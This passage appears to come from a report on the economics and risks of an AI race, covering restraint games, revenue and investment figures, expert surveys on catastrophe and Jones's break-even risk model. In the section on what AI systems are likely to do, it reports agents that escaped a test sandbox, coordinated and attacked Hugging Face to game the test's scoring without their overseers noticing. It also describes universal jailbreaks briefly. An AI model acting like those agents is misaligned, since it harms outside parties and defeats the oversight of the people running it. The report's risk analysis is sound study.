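Interim returns could even make restraint worthwhile against a rival that races. Abraham and colleagues say that in all their games a country will want to race if it believes its rival will. This is always true in the one-shot game, but in the repeated game it depends on the numbers. For example, if AGI is 19 rounds away on average and the gain from racing is 48, a country that earns 3 more per round by holding back than by joining the race can expect to earn 57 more before AGI arrives. That exceeds the gain from racing, so the country would hold back even if its rival raced.

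Abraham and colleagues note that the chance of AGI may rise from round to round as knowledge accumulates. Their condition for restraint keeps the chance and the stakes constant, but it can still show how much time a growing cost of catastrophe would have to catch up with the gain from racing. With an interim benefit of 2 per round, restraint can last even if the cost is 18 below the gain when AGI is nine rounds away, 8 below at four rounds, or 2 below at one round. The cost can stay below the gain as long as the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as the time remaining.

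Countries that look ahead may abandon restraint earlier than this calculation implies. Abraham and colleagues describe a standard result for a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Both sides race in the last round whatever happened before, so the threat of punishment can't deter racing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Threats can work in their model because the date of AGI is unknown. But if both countries could foresee roughly when restraint would fail, a threat to race after that date would deter neither of them, and the agreement could start to break down well before AGI was near.

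## How large the prize is and how fast it is growing

In the models so far, the modellers choose the size of the prize. The real prize is hard to estimate because the word covers four different amounts. The first is everything the world gains from advanced AI, including cheaper goods and faster science. The second is the part of that value that developers keep, as revenue and eventually as profit. The third is the winner's margin over the runner-up. For a state, that margin includes the fourth amount, the military and political harm of coming second, which doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

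Suppose an AI model saves a law firm $100 and the firm pays $20 for it. A rival's model at the same price would have saved $95. The total value is $100, of which the developer receives $20. Winning the sale is worth $20 to the developer, minus its costs, but the firm gains only $5 by using the better model instead of the rival's.

### Estimates of the total

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) expresses several estimates as growth rates for the world economy. The most cautious, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is a range with a midpoint of 1.25 percent extra output over ten years. Goldman Sachs estimates 7 percent over the same period. In a scenario with AGI, growth rises from about 2 percent to 18 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade.

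World output last year was $118 trillion, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The table applies each estimate to that figure for ten years and includes the historical growth rate of 2.07 percent for comparison.

| Estimate | Assumption | World output after ten years | Extra output in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 2.07% a year | $145 trillion | none |
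| Acemoglu | 1.25% above trend after ten years | $147 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% above trend after ten years | $155 trillion | $10 trillion |
| AGI scenario | 18% a year | $618 trillion | $473 trillion |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year | $1,627 trillion | $1,482 trillion |

The highest estimate adds about 800 times as much as the lowest. Most of the difference comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will do. A model like Acemoglu's multiplies the share of work that AI will do profitably within ten years by the average cost saving. If AI took over 5 percent of work and cut the cost of that work by a fifth, output would rise by about 1 percent. In explosive-growth models, AI replaces workers in nearly everything, including research and building more computers. The workforce then grows as fast as factories can make machines, and the extra output pays for still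 more machines.

How much AI could raise output depends heavily on the work it can't do. Suppose every product needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions. If AI made 5 percent of the work free, output could rise by at most about 5 percent, because people would still have to do the rest. If it made half the work free, output could double, and at 90 percent it could rise tenfold. The limit disappears only if AI does everything, but it is less strict if people can switch to products that need less human work.

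People who assume the same AI capabilities still disagree about growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes a scenario in which robots do household tasks faster and more reliably than people and run whole factories by 2030. Economists gave it an average probability of 14 percent. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the median economist expects US growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050 in this scenario, and the median AI expert expects 5.3 percent. Growth averaged about 4 percent during the postwar boom. So even if AI outdoes people at most tasks, the median economist expects only about a fifth of the growth in the 18 percent scenario.

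Such growth would still be worth a lot. The Institute calculates that the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 at 3.5 percent a year, against $43.7 trillion at the 2.5 percent economists expect overall. But these growth forecasts are judgments about an economy nobody has observed, and the economists may all be making the same mistakes.

Papers about the AI race often quote older figures from consultancies. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Growth Catalyst* (2025) still uses another common figure, $15.7 trillion by 2030, which comes from a 2017 PwC study. These figures describe the spread of AI through the whole economy, so they can't be used to estimate what a country would gain by having it first.

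The research firm IDC has a newer estimate of $22.5 trillion through 2031. Mint reports that Anthropic calls this probably too low in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, but a company selling shares has an interest in a high number. IDC's figure is a cumulative total, which over six years would come to less than $4 trillion a year, far below the 2023 estimate that Abraham and colleagues cite.

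### What developers earn

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Growth Catalyst* also quotes IDC's prediction that each new dollar a company spends on AI will generate another $4.90 elsewhere in the economy. At that ratio, sellers of AI would collect about 17 percent of the resulting economic activity. Those sellers include chip makers and consultants, so the developers of frontier models would get less.

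Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI, which is still private. Annualised revenue, or run rate, projects recent sales over a full year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | about $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
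| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Annualised revenue, end of September | $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Basis | Stock-market filing | Press reports, mostly from unnamed sources |

Anthropic's run rates come from its IPO filing, as described in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Auditors check the annual accounts in a US prospectus, but quarterly figures are normally unaudited, and a run rate is a projection. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes from an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the second-quarter figure is calculated from the growth rate it reports.

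The comparison also makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, and about the same two months earlier, according to people familiar with the company cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported from unnamed sources that annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. The later reports don't support that figure, though a different definition of revenue might explain part of the gap.

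Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed but is still very fast. Revenue rose 144 percent from the first quarter to the second and 47 percent from the second to the third. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that its growth could decline. But its run rate rose 14 percent in October, about the same monthly pace as in the third quarter. At that pace, revenue would almost quintuple in a year.

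The two companies' latest revenue run rates add up to about $131 billion, or 0.1 percent of world output, which is less than a tenth of the gain in Acemoglu's cautious estimate. That revenue is before costs, which have used up all of it at both companies.

### What companies are betting

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion planned in January. Abraham and colleagues quote a 2023 projection that private investment in AI would reach $200 billion a year. These four companies now spend more than that in a quarter, although not all of it is for AI. Bank of America expects spending of up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's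 *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Much of this money isn't coming from current business. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) finds that five companies, including Oracle, together spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations generated. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In a November survey of fund managers, 52 percent expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

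Companies invest because of what they expect to earn and what they fear losing. Two companies that each build a data centre to keep up with the other may spend twice as much without earning more between them. So a doubling of investment doesn't mean the prize has doubled.

The spending can itself make coming second more damaging for a company. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Many parts of its agreements are non-cancellable or require payment regardless of use. If its revenue stopped growing at $81 billion a year, the $70.7 billion would take 87 percent of it. OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. A company with such commitments needs to keep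 growing, so it loses more by holding back, even though the commitments don't make AI more valuable to the world.

### How long a lead lasts

A lead is worth more the longer it lasts. An analyst in PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on performance tests has a half-life of six to twelve months, which would leave between a sixteenth and a quarter of it after two years. The analyst expects customers to stay longer than the lead lasts, because switching suppliers is costly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have narrowed the gap in test scores but don't come with the same integration into a customer's systems.

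Sales in 2026 fit both parts of that judgment. OpenAI spent much of the year behind Anthropic, which had pulled ahead in coding tools. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stopped growing after customers reacted coolly to GPT-6.2. Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in October alone. One well-received model can therefore change which company is gaining within weeks. But OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion, so the weaker model seems to have hurt new sales more than existing ones.

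The runner-up can also benefit from the winner's work. Abraham and colleagues include this benefit in their model but don't estimate it. Competition among companies suggests how this happens. OpenAI cut prices aggressively while it tried to catch up, which moved value from developers to customers. Customers benefit from such cuts whichever company leads. A country without a leading developer can benefit in the same way, as long as the leader's government lets it buy the technology or its own firms can copy it.

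### Whether automated research could make a lead permanent

All of this evidence comes from a period when people still directed most AI research. The argument for a lasting advantage is that once the first developer automates its research, each better system would speed up the next improvement, so its lead would grow instead of fading as past leads have.

Anthropic has made a version of this argument to investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the company's business plan. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If its managers believe that, they think the gap between first and second place is much larger than the sales figures suggest.

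Faster progress can widen the gap in capability between the leader and the follower even if the delay between them doesn't grow, for example if the follower always reaches each level of capability six months after the leader.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |

A six-month lead matters little when progress is slow, but it could be decisive if capability doubled every month. But if progress later levelled off, the follower would fully catch up six months after that. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to do something the follower can't undo, such as sabotaging the follower's programme or taking control of the chips it needs.

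It is hard to tell from the published figures how much research AI already does. According to the PitchBook analyst, Anthropic merges more than 80 percent of its production code through Claude, its AI model, and its engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. These are Anthropic's own figures, and shipping eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much useful work.

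Coding is also only part of research, which includes choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them. If coding took half of the researchers' time and became eight times as fast, research would become about 1.8 times as fast. If coding took a quarter of their time, research would become about 1.3 times as fast.

Even a factor of 1.8 would matter if only one developer had it. That developer would make 1.8 months of progress each month and extend its lead by almost ten months in a year. But OpenAI sells coding tools too, and rivals with similar tools speed up together. If automation were already making leads permanent, the leading developer should be pulling away, yet OpenAI regained momentum in 2026 after falling behind. This is only weak evidence against a lasting lead, because a company might keep its best research system to itself.

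### What a state loses by coming second

For a government that fears military defeat, sales figures don't measure the cost of losing the race. In the worst case, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage and can dominate the loser. The political scientist James Fearon argues against this possibility in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He expects AGI to enable neither a first strike that reliably destroys a rival's nuclear weapons nor a perfect defence against them. Such operations are very complex, and nobody can rehearse them in realistic conditions. The defender can also use decoys, randomise its movements, disconnect its systems from networks and deliver its weapons in other ways.

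Fearon concludes that even a state with a massive economic and conventional military advantage from AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, that limits what the United States or China could lose by coming second. They could still suffer smaller losses, such as losing influence over standards and access to markets, and states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally wouldn't have the same protection.

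He considers AI-driven subversion of societies and the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups to be greater dangers. Both would threaten the winner as well as the loser, so they add to the cost of catastrophe and not to the winner's margin.

Governments might race even if Fearon is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A leader who fears that a rival is about to gain a disarming first strike might attack to prevent it, even if such a first strike is technically impossible.

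A small probability of domination can greatly increase the margin between first and second place. Suppose a government values an ordinary second place at 30 less than first place, but domination at 1,000 less. Its margin is 30 if it rules out domination and about 79 if it gives domination a 5 percent chance. Better evidence about nuclear deterrence could therefore reduce the pressure to race more than a large change in the economic forecasts would.

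### A larger total and a smaller margin

Sales show that the total and the margin can grow at different rates. Observer reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's had nearly tripled. The table's 2025 figures are calculated from those growth rates.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
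| Anthropic's revenue | about $1.4 billion | $17.0 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue | about $3.4 billion | $10 billion |
| Combined revenue | about $4.8 billion | $27.0 billion |
| Gap between first and second | about $2.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Gap as a share of combined revenue | about 42% | 26% |

The leader changed within the year. The two companies' combined revenue grew by a factor of about 5.6 and the gap between them by a factor of about 3.5, so the gap grew in dollars but shrank as a share of the total. Between the end of September and the end of October alone, the gap rose from about $21 billion to about $31 billion in annualised revenue. The accounting differences affect all of these numbers, and one year of sales from two companies can't establish a trend. Revenue from today's products is also a poor stand-in for the value of AGI.

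The dollar gap is the relevant one for Abraham and colleagues' game because it has to be compared with the cost of catastrophe in the same units. If the gap had shrunk only as a share of the total, the gain from racing could still have risen.

The total can also grow while the margin falls in absolute terms. With the stakes used earlier, 100 for first place and 20 for second, the gain from racing is a fifth of the margin, or 16, so an expected catastrophe cost of 10 isn't enough to make mutual restraint stable. If the technology spreads quickly and the stakes rise to 300 for first place and 260 for second, the two countries together receive 560 instead of 120, but the gain from racing falls to 8 and the same catastrophe cost is enough. If first place rose to 300 but automated research or a successful first strike kept second place at 20, the gain would rise to 56.

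## How likely a catastrophe is and whether the danger grows with capability

Estimating the expected cost of a catastrophe requires knowing how likely one is. Researchers cannot calculate that probability from past cases, because no AI system has caused anything close to the 100 million deaths that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use as their threshold. They have instead asked experts for their judgment, tested what AI systems can do and investigated smaller accidents.

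### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals answered. One question asked how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. That round included answers from 1,580 researchers, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

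For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to kill more than 10 percent of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

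*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. They used a much lower threshold for a catastrophe, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

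| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Medians 1%, 5%, 10% |
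| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar | 2030 | 21.5% for the likeliest of the 24 risks |

The highest near-term estimate uses the loosest definition of catastrophe, since $100 billion in losses is less than five times the cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. The AI Impacts question concerns a far more severe outcome, but it combines human extinction with a permanent loss of influence over the future, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats separately. People would still be alive after such a loss, and showing that it would be permanent takes more evidence than showing that it would be severe.

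Experts also disagree widely. The researchers' answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of below 0.01 percent from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and above 95 percent from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

Some current and former staff at AI laboratories worry about catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on twelve interviews with current and former laboratory staff, reports one estimate of about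 a half and another of at least 10 percent. The interviewers found the participants through their own contacts and acknowledge that the group isn't representative.

Asking AI systems to estimate the risk doesn't add independent evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10 percent and the spread was narrow, probably because the models had learned from published polls.

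### Whether the answers have moved

The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2023, although AI improved quickly in between. In 2016, researchers gave machines a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In 2023, they gave the same chance for 2047. These answers are consistent if a researcher thinks human-level machines are equally dangerous whenever they arrive, because the question about extremely bad outcomes has no deadline.

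By the end of 2024, the median had doubled to 10 percent, and the date had come forward to 2042. The doubling probably overstates the change, because the mean rose by only two percentage points and one of three versions of the question already had a median of 10 percent in 2023. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance was between 38 and 51 percent in 2023, depending on the version, and 51 percent across the three versions in 2024. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small rise in that share to just over half is enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

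All these answers predate the systems of 2025 and 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll, in which the publication Cybernews reached 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 percent found it not at all plausible. The sample is small and the question is new, so the results can't be treated as a continuation of the earlier series.

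Low response rates are a weakness of the AI Impacts results. In 2023, 15 percent of the researchers it contacted took part, and in 2024 about 10 percent of nearly 20,000 did. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried the field is. The survey's lead author argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this effect is small. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. The median was also 5 percent among people who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines.

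That last check is persuasive evidence that activists didn't produce the result, but it doesn't show what the other 85 percent think. Staff of the leading developers are probably underrepresented too, because their companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples.

An uncorrected sample can be far more skewed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5 percent among people who attended a Harvard talk on the subject. Self-selection is only part of the explanation, because the organisers also changed the AI Impacts question. They added a remark about "unimpeded" development and had people choose from ranges instead of giving any number they liked.

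Wording can matter even more than who answers. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when all occupations could be automated, instead of all tasks, the date by which respondents gave even odds moved from 2042 to 2098. Experts also have no track record on human-level AI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, so nobody can check whether events they give a 10 percent chance happen a tenth of the time. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but poor evidence on whether its probability is 2 percent or 20.

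### What AI systems can do

Tests of dangerous abilities have a clearer trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it put the doubling time for this length at eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends. They also completed nearly all of the longest tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), so the test can hardly measure stronger models.

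AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one with weak defences, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a much harder network, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

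These results don't mean that the models could break into any company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what the test left out, including human defenders and some standard Windows protections. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably compromise hardened organisations.

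Abilities that only the leading companies have today also spread quickly. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, reach the cyber abilities of closed models four to seven months later, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI used a ten-point scale to rate how workable AI-written protocols were for laboratory work with toxic chemicals and dangerous pathogens. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the scores for bacteriology and virology passed AISI's threshold of 5 during 2025 and that bacteriology was close to 9 by 2026. Chemistry scores were lower but had also passed the threshold by 2026. An attacker with a workable protocol would still need materials and practical skill, although the UK government's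 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AI already helps non-experts with laboratory work they previously couldn't do.

AI developers set their own capability thresholds, at which they promise stricter precautions. Each company decides where to set its thresholds and whether it has crossed them, so it isn't an independent judge, and its competitors may choose different ones.

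AI's ability to do AI research could speed up the growth of its other abilities. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues from preliminary evidence that automated research could produce years of progress in months or less, though its conclusions are very uncertain.

### What AI systems are likely to do

A test in which researchers tell a model to attack a network shows only what it could do. The danger in ordinary use also depends on how often someone asks for an attack or the model starts one itself, and on whether anyone stops it. Suppose people give a model a million tasks, it attempts a break-in during one task in 100,000, and a tenth of its attempts succeed, which results in one break-in. A successor that always succeeds but attempts a break-in only once in a million tasks would also cause one break-in over a million tasks, and ten if people used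 it ten times as much.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and game it, according to SMARTmania's summary of the findings. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article says that OpenAI's researchers didn't know about the break-in while the test was running, and that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

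The incidents show that large numbers of agents can reach real systems without authorisation and without the people responsible for them noticing. More than half of the agents joined in, so this wasn't a quirk of one copy. But the agents were communicating, so their 700 decisions are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. They were also being tested on their hacking skills, which may make an attack more likely than it would be in office work.

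The incidents are much weaker evidence of how common such behaviour is, because nobody outside the companies knows how many agents ran without trouble. Companies also choose what to disclose, and several disclosures in one summer may partly reflect a more careful search after the first. The incidents also don't show how severe an accident could become. The July attack hit one company and caused far less harm than the 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage that the Forecasting Research Institute counts as a major harm event. The median expert on its panel gives a 62 percent chance of at least one such event by 2050.

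### Reasons to expect less danger

Some safeguards have improved. Computer Weekly reports that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to ignore its safety rules across many kinds of request, but needed several hours after several generations of models. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. The Delphi experts thought cost-effective measures would lower all 24 risks, though five would stay above 10 percent.

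OpenAI says its Astra model is safer than earlier ones, although an analyst at Bloomberg Economics notes that it may be less transparent. A developer's favourable rating of its own product is weak evidence on its own, and weaker still if outsiders can see less of how the model reaches its decisions.

Some reasons for doubting a catastrophe don't depend on safeguards. Just over half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought human-level AI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, which would leave more time to prepare. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead governments to require protection before one could kill a tenth of humanity. Their view is the opposite of Tan's view of warning shots, and it holds only if the early disasters are survivable and governments act on them.

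LeCun has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Evolution gave that desire to some animals, he says, but engineers needn't build it into machines. This is a good reply to stories in which a machine comes to hate people. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for his argument, because the agents needed no desire for power. They broke into the company because they were trying to do well on a test.

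### From probabilities to a hazard curve

Fudenberg and Koh's models require a hazard for each distance between the leading system and the safety threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates come closest to providing this because they cover several dates and two levels of capability. They imply the following average chances of a catastrophe per year, given that none has happened before.

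| Period | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

With rapid progress, the yearly danger is about the same until 2050 and then halves. These figures track danger over time rather than by level of capability. AI would presumably keep improving after 2050, so the experts may expect safety to catch up, or they may have given round numbers. Each figure is also the median answer to a separate question, so together they may not match any one expert's view.

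The two columns show that experts think more capable AI is more dangerous. But two levels of capability can't show whether the risk rises faster or more slowly as AI improves, because a curve that steepens and one that flattens can pass through the same two points. The difference between the columns also measures the effect of faster progress everywhere, not the risk that one company or country adds by racing.

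The absence of a catastrophe so far is only slight evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been 9 percent a year since the release of ChatGPT four years ago, the chance of getting through without a catastrophe would still have been about 70 percent, compared with 99 percent if the risk had been 0.2 percent a year.

Capability tests provide regular measurements, but they measure task length, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's model measures capability by the time spent developing at full speed. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent for systems that can handle one-hour tasks, 2 percent for ten-hour tasks and 3 percent for hundred-hour tasks. Plotted against task length in hours, the hazard flattens quickly. Plotted against development time, it rises in a straight line if each tenfold increase in task length takes equally long, and accelerates if each takes half as long as the one before. AISI's shrinking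 doubling times point towards acceleration, but only if the hazard rises by the same amount with each doubling of task length, which nobody has shown.

In the Zero Energy result, one model failed every time and its successors always succeeded, so danger may jump whenever systems gain an important ability. Separate jumps for hacking, biology and automated research would violate Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that danger jumps only once, at the safety threshold. Danger could also level off, since a system that can already break into most networks gains little from more skill, and defenders can use the same tools.

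If safeguards stay the same, the danger can reasonably be expected to rise with capability. If safeguards improve too, the evidence doesn't show whether the hazard stays flat, levels off or accelerates as capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh prove some of their results only for a hazard that doesn't accelerate, so it is unclear whether those results apply.

Developers could narrow the uncertainty by measuring each new model under the same conditions and publishing how many unauthorised actions its agents take per million tasks. Outsiders could then see whether small accidents become more common as capability grows. They would still have to guess how many small accidents to expect for each catastrophe, and that ratio may change as the systems become more powerful.

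## Weighing the prize against the catastrophe in one unit

The surveys don't settle whether the probability of a catastrophe is 2 percent or 20 percent. Some economists instead ask how high that probability could be before the benefits of AI stopped being worth the risk. To answer, they have to measure extra income and the risk of death on the same scale.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they set safety rules. Such values reflect how people treat small risks. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying values their life at $10 million. If a 40-year-old has 40 years left, each year is worth about $250,000. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in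 a year.

A year of life is worth more than a person spends to live it because the first dollars, which go to food and shelter, matter far more than the last. Economists measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value with the coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, utility (their measure of wellbeing) is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If it is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility approaches an upper limit.

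### The break-even risk

A simplified example shows how much this number matters. It uses Jones's figure of six but isn't his own calculation. If today's consumption is 1 and the utility of death is 0, a year of life today has a utility of 6. A year at consumption c has a utility of 6 + ln(c) if utility is logarithmic and 7 − 1/c if risk aversion is 2.

Suppose AI would raise everyone's consumption to c immediately and permanently, but might first kill everyone. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival multiplied by the new utility equals today's utility of 6, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/(new utility).

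| Rise in consumption | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% | 8% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth raises utility only from 6 to 7, and a tenfold rise in consumption already brings nine tenths of that gain. A catastrophe could reduce utility from 6 to zero. Once the gain levels off, further economic growth justifies hardly any additional risk.

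At a risk aversion of 2, the loss, by contrast, grows as people get richer. A year of life is worth 13 years of consumption to people who consume twice as much as today, and 69 years to people who consume ten times as much. Each further gamble therefore offers richer people a smaller gain and a larger potential loss.

The danger can therefore overtake the prize even if the prize grows much faster. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles consumption and adds two percentage points to the total probability of extinction. The table uses a risk aversion of 2.

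| Generations of AI | Consumption | Probability of extinction | Highest acceptable probability | Expected utility (6 without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 7.7% | 6.37 |
| 2 | 4 | 4% | 11.1% | 6.48 |
| 3 | 8 | 6% | 12.7% | 6.46 |
| 4 | 16 | 8% | 13.5% | 6.38 |
| 8 | 256 | 16% | 14.2% | 5.88 |

People would do best to stop after the second generation, and by the eighth they would be worse off than if they had never built AI. With logarithmic utility, they would do best to continue for about 21 generations. So which stake is larger depends on how people value extra wealth, as well as on how fast wealth and danger grow.

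### How much risk Jones's models accept

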